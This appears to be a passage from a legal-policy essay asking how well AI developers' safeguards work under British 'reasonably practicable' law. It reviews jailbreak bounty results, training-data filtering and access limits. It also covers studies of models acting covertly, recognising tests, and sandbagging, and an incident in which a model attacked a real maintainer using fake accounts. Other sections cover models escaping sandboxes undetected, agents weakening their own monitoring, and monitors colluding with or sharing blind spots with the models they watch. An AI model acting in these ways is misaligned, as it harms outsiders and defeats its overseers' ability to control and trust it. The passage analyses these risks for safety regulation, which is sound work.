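The Supreme Court criticised another part of *Harris* in 2011, but not its treatment of the missing trial. No court appears to have made a rule that distinguishes doubt the employer could have resolved from doubt nobody could have resolved. The results are fairly consistent where the employer could have found out more. British Rail lost in *Harris*, and the Coal Board lost in *Edwards*, where its officials had never considered supporting the road. The results are less consistent where nobody could have found out. The owner won in *Marshall*, where no one could have detected the slickenside. In *McGhee*, no doctor could have said whether showers would have protected the claimant. The employer lost, but only after admitting that it should have provided showers.

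An AI developer can have both kinds of doubt about the same safeguard. A court following *Harris* would probably expect the developer to count how many planted commands a monitor catches. A British court would have only *Marshall* and *McGhee* to guide it on how often the monitor would stop a disaster that has never happened, and neither case is a close match.

### AI developers in court

No court in Britain, Australia or the United States appears to have decided whether an AI developer's safeguards met any of these tests. The nearest disputes are American claims for damages. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself, saying among other things that the app lacked adequate protections for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, without deciding whether they were right. The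 parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether better safeguards would have made a difference.

The first court to decide such a case will probably rely heavily on the developer's own documents. Harris won his appeal largely because of British Rail's letters and minutes, in which staff had identified the problem and proposed a trial. AI developers keep far more detailed records of what they tested, what their engineers recommended and which safeguards they chose to leave out.

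## How well safeguards against misuse hold up

A court following *Harris* would expect a developer to have run the tests that were easy to run. Developers and outsiders have run many tests of safeguards against misuse (harm that people do with a model, rather than harm from the model's own misbehaviour). They have measured how often some safeguards block attacks, how long skilled people need to beat them, and what they cost. None of these figures is the efficacy e, but some are good enough to show whether e is probably above or below a break-even value.

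### Refusal training and filters

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic trained input and output filters on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. To test them, it offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total and submitted 113 reports. None of their methods worked on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give to count.

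That version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was of no commercial use. The researchers then built the set of filters mentioned earlier, which refused only an extra 0.38% of requests. This second version blocked 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model with refusal training alone. But the outside testers had not attacked it, so the result against human attackers and the acceptable refusal rate came from different systems.

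Another comparison in the paper gives nearly the same result for refusal training as the 14% figure. In a sample of the testers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against a model trained to refuse, so the training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. An input filter cut the success rate to 2%, and both filters together cut it to 0.5%. These prompts were all deliberate jailbreak attempts. Refusal training probably works much better against people who simply ask for something harmful and give up when the model refuses.

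A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 design, set to refuse very little, with three newer ones. Testers again tried to get answers to weapons questions, this time eight of them. A method that worked on more than five counted as a serious flaw.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design |
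|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 flaws in the 2025 design were universal jailbreaks, which took the testers an average of 27 hours each to find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, and its one serious flaw took 30 hours to find.

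The cost certainly fell, but the gain in strength is less certain than it appears from the table. If the final version had been as weak as the 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 serious flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Test results also depend on who does the testing. The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but according to a footnote in the paper, outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The 4,720 hours spent in the 2025 study averaged only about 26 hours per person.

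### Attackers with more skill

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, covers models released up to October 2025. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but its expert staff have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

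Progress has also been uneven. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies (2025) reported that breaking safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much safer, as differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The Institute thinks the effort developers put into their defences mattered most.

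Hours of expert time may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, instead estimates how much money an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four models. The estimate was $58 for the weakest model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost above $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

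GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the Institute's tests. The Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's account of OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model). Before release, OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about. FAR.AI's result may partly reflect those fixes, but FAR.AI also used a fixed set of known techniques, while the Institute's staff could invent new ones. A developer trying to impress a regulator could truthfully cite either test.

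More recently, Anthropic reported that it had so far found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, though it had deliberately set the filters to block some harmless requests as well. Broad filters inconvenience users more than the narrow ones in the table. Puresource News reports that filters switched users to an older model in up to 5% of early Fable 5 sessions.

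### Why a block rate is not efficacy

A filter that blocks 95% of attacks may remove much less than 95% of the risk, because attackers can try again. Someone with 20 different methods, each with an independent 5% chance of working, has a 64% chance that at least one will. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a test of 15 models, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, but attacks that continued over several messages succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.2% and 11.2%. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages, so no rule of thumb converts one rate into the other.

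A block rate can also understate how much a filter hinders an attacker. Some crimes need many correct answers in a row, and the best tester in the 2025 study got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. If an attacker needs ten answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a slightly more generous version of this model and conclude that filters could reduce the help an attacker gets by several orders of magnitude. The real reduction is probably smaller, because attackers can look up a missing step elsewhere or ask someone who knows it.

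The most careful attempt to get from test results to risk is Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They treat a safeguard as something that wastes an attacker's time. The expected harm in a year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- a is the number of attempts in a year.
- D is the damage that a successful attempt does.
- f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going.
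- p(t) is the chance that someone who spends t hours succeeds.

Tests with paid attackers measure how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer adds those hours to the time each attempt would have taken with an unprotected model, which lowers p(t), and then recalculates the harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a complicated crime. The work takes 200 hours with an unprotected model and 400 hours without AI, and everyone who finishes it succeeds. The time attackers will work before giving up is spread evenly between 100 and 500 hours. In that case, 75 of them succeed with an unprotected model and 25 succeed without AI.

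| Time needed to beat the safeguards | Attackers who succeed | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Just under 75 | 0.06% |
| 7 hours | 73 | 2% |
| 70 hours | 57 or 58 | 23% |
| 200 hours or more | 25 | 67% |

The first two times are how long the Institute's expert needed for each of the two systems. If a novice takes ten times as long as the expert, the second system's safeguards remove 23% of the risk instead of 2%. The £20 million filter in the earlier example had a break-even efficacy of 4% with a disproportion factor of 10, so the developer's legal duty could depend on how much slower novices are. The Institute hasn't published that figure. No safeguard in this example can remove more than 67% of the risk, because some attackers would succeed without AI.

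One successful attacker can also invalidate the calculation if their method leaks online, because others then need only a few minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to fix any failing safeguard within a month. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit after such a leak, because the crime itself took a long time to carry out. Their method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests. They also call it a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and most of those inputs (the number of attackers, their patience, the damage) concern people nobody has surveyed.

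A safeguard's effect also depends on which other models are available. FAR.AI points out that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. If an equally capable model costs $58 to break, a safeguard that raises the cost of breaking its rival to $14,000 may only divert attackers to the $58 model, and would then prevent almost no misuse. Every developer could use that as a reason to leave its safeguard out, and then no model would have one. A regulator would have to accept this result if it judged each company separately, but could avoid it by asking what the safeguard would achieve if the company's competitors had one too.

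### How much the model adds

A safeguard can remove only the harm that a model's help would have caused, and for biological weapons the amount of that harm is very uncertain. The best evidence is the trial with 153 novices whose results forecasters had tried to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that only four of the 77 people who had AI models with the safety filters off completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had no AI models.

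With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore also looked at smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 they tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

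That range limits what any safeguard could do. Suppose a perfect filter denied AI to novices like these, and they used the internet instead. If AI multiplies their success by 1.42, the filter prevents 30% of the successes. At the top of the range it prevents 62%, but at the bottom, where AI misleads people more than it helps them, it increases successes by 35%. A perfect filter's efficacy could therefore be above or below the 40% needed to break even with a disproportion factor of 1.

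A regulator could count only the harm that AI *adds*. A perfect filter would then have an efficacy of 100% by definition, but the size of the added harm would be unknown and might be zero. This moves the uncertainty from e to p, so the developer still could not judge what is reasonably practicable.

The result also depends on what the researchers measure. In one UK AI Security Institute study, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan of those with only the internet. Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one, as many of the novices in the other trial found. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

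Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", according to its system card, *Claude Fable 5*. The company still judged the model to be below its threshold for help with making novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. If models now help threat actors more than they did in 2025, safeguards have more risk to remove, but no one has measured how much more.

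For filters, the fall in cost matters more than any of this. Suppose the £20 million filter cost £2 million instead, which is a smaller proportional saving than Anthropic made on computing. Its break-even efficacy would drop from 4% to 0.4% with a factor of 10, and from 40% to 4% with a factor of 1. A filter that delays a skilled attacker for 7 hours, and a novice for longer, probably removes more than 0.4% of the risk, unless an equally good unprotected model is available. The evidence would therefore support requiring a developer to have filters for questions about weapons, at least with a high factor. It would not support requiring filters that an expert can beat in 10 minutes, unless they turned out to stop many casual offenders.

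Refusal training is harder to judge because developers do it as part of making a usable assistant and seldom report its cost separately. It is probably cheap enough that a regulator could justify requiring it because it deters some people. But a developer deciding whether a dangerous model is fit to release can rely very little on a safeguard that stops one jailbreak in eight.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

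Filters and refusals do little to prevent misuse once people can download a model, because they can run it without the filters and train the refusals away. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. One alternative is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

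In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data they had filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about such threats, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects were no lower. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

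The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the models had learned little after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much training as the other safeguards withstood. However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a government or a rich criminal group could do much more training.

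The method leaves a gap, because a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, such as through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues partly closed this gap by adding a second safeguard. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that developers increasingly combine safeguards in this way so that the failure of one does less damage. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood the strongest attack.

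Feakins and colleagues had assumed that training data is too vast to clean completely. This study suggests that incomplete cleaning can still work, though only in models that were tiny by 2026 standards. A much larger model might infer some of what it had not read. The questions also tested background knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

The cost is known well enough for a break-even calculation. If a training run costs £500 million, 1% of that is £5 million. Suppose the model is used for one year, with the same expected loss of £50 million as before. To break even, the filtering must remove 10% of the risk with a factor of 1, or 1% with a factor of 10. The study doesn't show that it would remove 10%. A regulator could reasonably conclude that it would remove 1% for an open-weight model, where few other safeguards survive. For a closed model that already has good filters,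 the extra benefit is unknown, and biologists would lose a knowledgeable assistant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could give trusted users the missing material through a separate database.

### Limits on access

A developer can also restrict who may use a model. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 to selected partners only and gave the public Fable 5, which passes requests through filters. When a filter detects cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore did about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, while Mythos 5 did far better. Members of the public who don't try to get round the filters gain almost no extra hacking ability from the new model, but they keep what Opus 4.8 already offered.

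That is unusually good evidence of what a safeguard keeps from users, but the effect doesn't last. Once a comparable model is free to download, restricting public access to the original achieves very little. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

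Access limits are also expensive, because the developer loses sales. Suppose that restricting a model costs £25 million a month in profit, or £300 million a year, and that unrestricted release would add an expected £50 million a year of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, the limit must remove 60% of that harm to break even, which is plausible for the first few months if the partners are trustworthy and nobody steals the weights. With a factor of 1, it would have to remove 600%, which is impossible, so the developer may release the model at once. The evidence can therefore support a break-even judgement for a short restriction, but the developer would have to repeat the calculation whenever a rival released a similar model.

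A short delay can still permanently prevent some harm. The Institute calls the period before attackers get a new ability an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use the same ability during this period to find and repair weaknesses. How much risk the limit removes depends on how many weaknesses they repair before the open models catch up.

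## How well alignment training and monitoring hold up

A developer can learn how well a filter stops criminals by paying people to attack it. Harm from the model's own conduct is harder to study, because the developer has to create a situation where the model could misbehave and observe what it does. The main safeguards against this harm are alignment training, which is meant to make misconduct less likely, and monitoring, which is meant to catch what the training fails to prevent. Tests have found large effects for some alignment training and useful effects for monitoring, but nobody has turned these results into a value of e that a court could rely on.

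### Training against hidden misconduct

The early evidence on RLHF was mixed. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that the model gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. A year later, researchers at Anthropic found that assistants trained with RLHF tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. In early 2024, an Anthropic-led team trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain trigger, and they still did so after standard safety training. The models in these studies were much weaker than today's and rarely worked as agents, but RLHF still has the same basic weakness, because raters can reward only what they can see and the most worrying misconduct is hidden.

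In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce hidden misconduct. They used deliberative alignment to teach models written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or doing badly in a test on purpose. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of runs before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

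If that fall in covert actions is treated as a measure of efficacy, the training was 97% effective. But the trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the fall.

Better recognition of tests could in principle account for all of the measured improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs that it takes to be real, and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests before training and 98% afterwards, measured misconduct falls from 8% to 0.2%. This is a 97.5% reduction, even though the training has had no effect on the model's behaviour in real use. Nothing suggests that o3 was such an extreme case, but the headline figures would look much the same if it were.

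### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally got some evidence from outside a simulation while testing models' hacking skills with internet access enabled and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

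The Institute had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. It said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that such instructions had not clearly seemed "necessary when using models with alignment training". Even a specialist testing body had relied on a safeguard whose effect in that situation nobody had measured.

In October the Institute published its analysis of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first replayed the incident with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would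 harm a real person and was out of scope.

A developer can't judge alignment training by asking the model questions. Mythos 5 gave the right answers and then acted against them. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", because its invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed it to continue the task.

The researchers also tried adding an explicit section telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they rightly found concerning, but the instruction stopped it in the other 22. In that one setting, a few lines of text that cost almost nothing were 88% effective on top of the model's training. Any developer that left out such an instruction would find it hard to argue that adding it was not reasonably practicable.

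### Fewer attacks, more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They ran eight models through the challenges several times and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider |
|---|---|---|
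| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked in at most 1% of runs. If better training explains the whole difference, it removed at least 98% of the attacks. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic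 and the Institute disagree about which explanation is right.

Excluding the runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't work very well as a remedy, because a model can apparently recognise a test, or be capable of recognising one, without writing about it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 after the task what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea during it.

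Awareness can also make the figures too high. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. If it attacked partly because it treated the outsiders as fictional, the 32% could overstate how often it would attack real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such misconduct seriously, because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. The belief also appears in ordinary work, and they cite an OpenAI figure that models voiced it in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

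### Watching actions and reading reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors given a model's written reasoning did better than monitors given only its actions. It also found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and described frontier models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

Researchers had worried for some time that this would not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) pointed out that it might depend on how developers trained models at the time. For example, training a model to give answers that look good can also push it to produce reasoning that looks good, because the same weights produce both. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight was likely to erode.

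By December the Institute was reporting, based on tests of models before release, that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

One test measures how much a model can work out without writing anything down. The best earlier model could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. This limits monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has nothing to check when the model can solve the problem without writing any.

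The researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when told to, and the Institute gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a later model that the Institute identifies only by a code name. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

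The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, only about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. Alignment training contributed more than the monitor to preventing undetected escapes, at least for a model that had been openly told to misbehave. The monitor also can't be credited with stopping all of the other 55% of attempts, because some may have failed without its help.

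Developers have reported similar declines. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning could be monitored. OpenAI also found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

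### What makes reasoning less readable

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the causes. It tracks two abilities that affect monitoring, which are how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Models reasoned better without writing when their initial training had made them better at predicting text, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

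Neither ability shows that a model is hiding anything, and Wang and colleagues call both imperfect proxies. But they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is a problem for OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a "core pillar" of its safety cases.

The change has been quick. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their chains of thought as a reassuring limitation.

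A developer can make a model harder to monitor without meaning to. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes this happening after apparently harmless training in the style of a persona, though nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. A company could therefore make its monitor less effective by improving or restyling the model, without changing the monitor itself. Under ONR's continuing duty, even a routine update would then be a reason to test the monitor again.

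The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer that follows. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less readable for different reasons, and monitoring improved each time. The training also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. If this also works on the largest models, inspectors could suggest it when they ask what more a developer could do.

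No one yet knows what a monitor is worth in pounds. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of many monitoring techniques that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". A cheap monitor probably still passes the cost test with a disproportion factor of 10, because it only has to remove a few per cent of the risk.

### From test results to real use

Estimates of how often Claude models attack outsiders vary widely. In the Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of roughly 481 million of the company's own transcripts found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's system.

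Both figures are correct, but neither is the rate for a customer's agent. According to Cyber Daily, the Institute had misconfigured its task so that it had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. Most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, by contrast, gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in hacking tests from the same outside supplier, which had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four.

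To get e from a test result, a developer would have to know how often its customers put agents into situations like those in the test, and whether the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested. More realistic tests would help, but as models get better at detecting small inconsistencies, each improvement in realism is likely to stay effective for less time.

### Failures too rare to count

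Some failures are so rare, or so serious, that testers never see one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases.

A count of zero still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a model fails with probability r in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence by setting this equal to 5%:

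(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 trials without a failure. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out a million tasks a year could face about 3,000 failures.

Opus 5.5 never tried to attack an outsider in 300 runs, so on this rule its rate could be as high as 1% even in that test. The actual upper limit is higher, because the 300 runs consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each. If the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, the runs would amount to only 100 trials, and the rate could be as high as 3%.

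Efficacy is harder to estimate than a single failure rate because it depends on two rates, one with the training and one without. If a model fails in 5 of 1,000 trials before a new stage of training and in none of 1,000 afterwards, the rate afterwards could still be 0.3%. The training may therefore have removed only 40% of the failures, even if the earlier rate of 0.5% is exactly right. In the example of the £20 million filter, 40% was just enough to break even with a factor of 1. If the model had failed only once in the first 1,000 trials, the developer couldn't rule out that the training had done harm.

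If testers see no failures with or without the safeguard, as may happen with sabotage, they learn nothing about e. The test results would be the same whether the training prevents sabotage or has no effect on a model that would never have sabotaged anything.

Testers can make failures more common by building harsher situations. The UK AI Security Institute has done this by starting a model partway through a task that an earlier model had begun to sabotage, to see whether the new model reports the sabotage or continues it. Few customers' agents will ever meet such a situation, however. Realistic tests produce too few failures, and so far nobody has a good way to estimate realistic failure rates from artificial tests.

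### Results that expire

One measurement of a safeguard may not hold for later models, as the OpenAI rows in the table above show. GPT-5.5 made no attempts to attack outsiders, GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. AISI found the increase when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and reported it in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

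The reasons the models gave suggest why the good result didn't last. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. Its record of zero attacks may therefore have reflected limited ability more than its training. A regulator who had accepted that record as proof of good alignment would have been badly wrong two models later.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, improved after Mythos 5, so a developer can't assume a steady trend in either direction and has to measure each new model.

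### Layers that fail together

Since no single safeguard is reliable, developers use several. Multiplying their failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if the safeguards fail independently. In that case, if alignment training prevents 90% of harmful actions and a monitor catches 90%, then 10% of 10%, or 1%, should get past both.

That is right only if the monitor does as well on the actions that training failed to prevent as on any others. The correct sum is

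share that gets past both = share the training misses × share *of those* that the monitor misses

The table keeps the training at 90% and varies how the monitor does on what is left.

| Leftover actions that the monitor misses | Actions that get past both | Monitor's efficacy, given the training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 30% | 3% | 70% |
| 60% | 6% | 40% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% |

In the third row, six times as much harm gets through as the simple multiplication predicts. Only the last column matters for the legal test, because the test is always about what the *next* measure adds. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions in general could catch only 40%, or none, of those that a model still takes after alignment training.

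One reason to expect this is that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the same justification the model did. Mythos 5, for example, attacked people after concluding in its reasoning that they weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because it would have accepted the model's justification. The monitor would then have missed the same flaw that training did.

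The monitor is often a language model, perhaps from the same company and with similar training, so it may share the blind spots of the model it checks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring a model's reasoning to work, and lists collusion between the monitor and the model as one way the monitoring can fail.

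Safeguards don't always fail together. 凤凰网科技 reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, which their training should have prevented. Their written reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, so a monitor that read it had a fair chance of catching them. Safeguards that work in different ways are also less likely to share a weakness. For example, if a company removes passwords that its agent doesn't need, the agent can't use them, even if its reasons for using them seem good to both the agent and the monitor.

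The company in the earlier example planned to test its monitor by having engineers plant harmful commands. That measures how well the monitor catches commands that engineers thought of, which come without plausible reasoning about why they are harmless. The monitor's efficacy depends on how well it catches the harmful commands that a model would still issue despite its training, and the better the training, the fewer of those the company has to test it on.

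## Whether industry practice can stand in for proof

A developer that had to measure every safeguard for every new model would spend a great deal on testing and often still not know how well the safeguards worked. Most employers never have to do this. A joinery firm that fits the standard guard to its saws needn't show how many injuries the guard prevents, because others established that long ago. If careful AI developers all used much the same safeguards, a company might meet its legal duty by using them too, without measuring their efficacy each time.

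### What ONR means by good practice

Relevant good practice means the controls that ONR normally accepts as enough in similar circumstances. These controls include equipment, training, schedules for inspection and testing, and methods of analysing risk.

"Good" here means good enough. The best-run plant in the country may do more than the law requires, and ONR tells its inspectors that they should not normally hold others to that standard. (Fingleton's complaint that standards ratchet upwards suggests that some do.) Inspectors look for good practice in four kinds of source, which ONR ranks by the weight a court would probably give them:

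- approved codes of practice
- guidance that regulators publish
- other written sources, such as national standards and the guidance of industry bodies
- unwritten but well-established habits in an industry

Under the 1974 Act, if the prosecution proves that a company ignored a relevant part of an approved code, the court must find against the company on that point unless the company complied with the law in some other way. Relevant good practice in general does not have this legal force. ONR describes it as a regulator's policy concept, which no statute mentions. A court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive, but a duty-holder may do something different if that also reduces the risk to ALARP.

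"Relevant" is the hardest part of "relevant good practice" to apply to AI, because good practice helps less in novel circumstances. ONR also wants good practice reviewed regularly. AI controls can go out of date faster than a saw guard does. Controls that were good enough for GPT-5.5 might be inadequate for GPT-6 Astra, which attacked outsiders far more often in tests.

### The knitting factories

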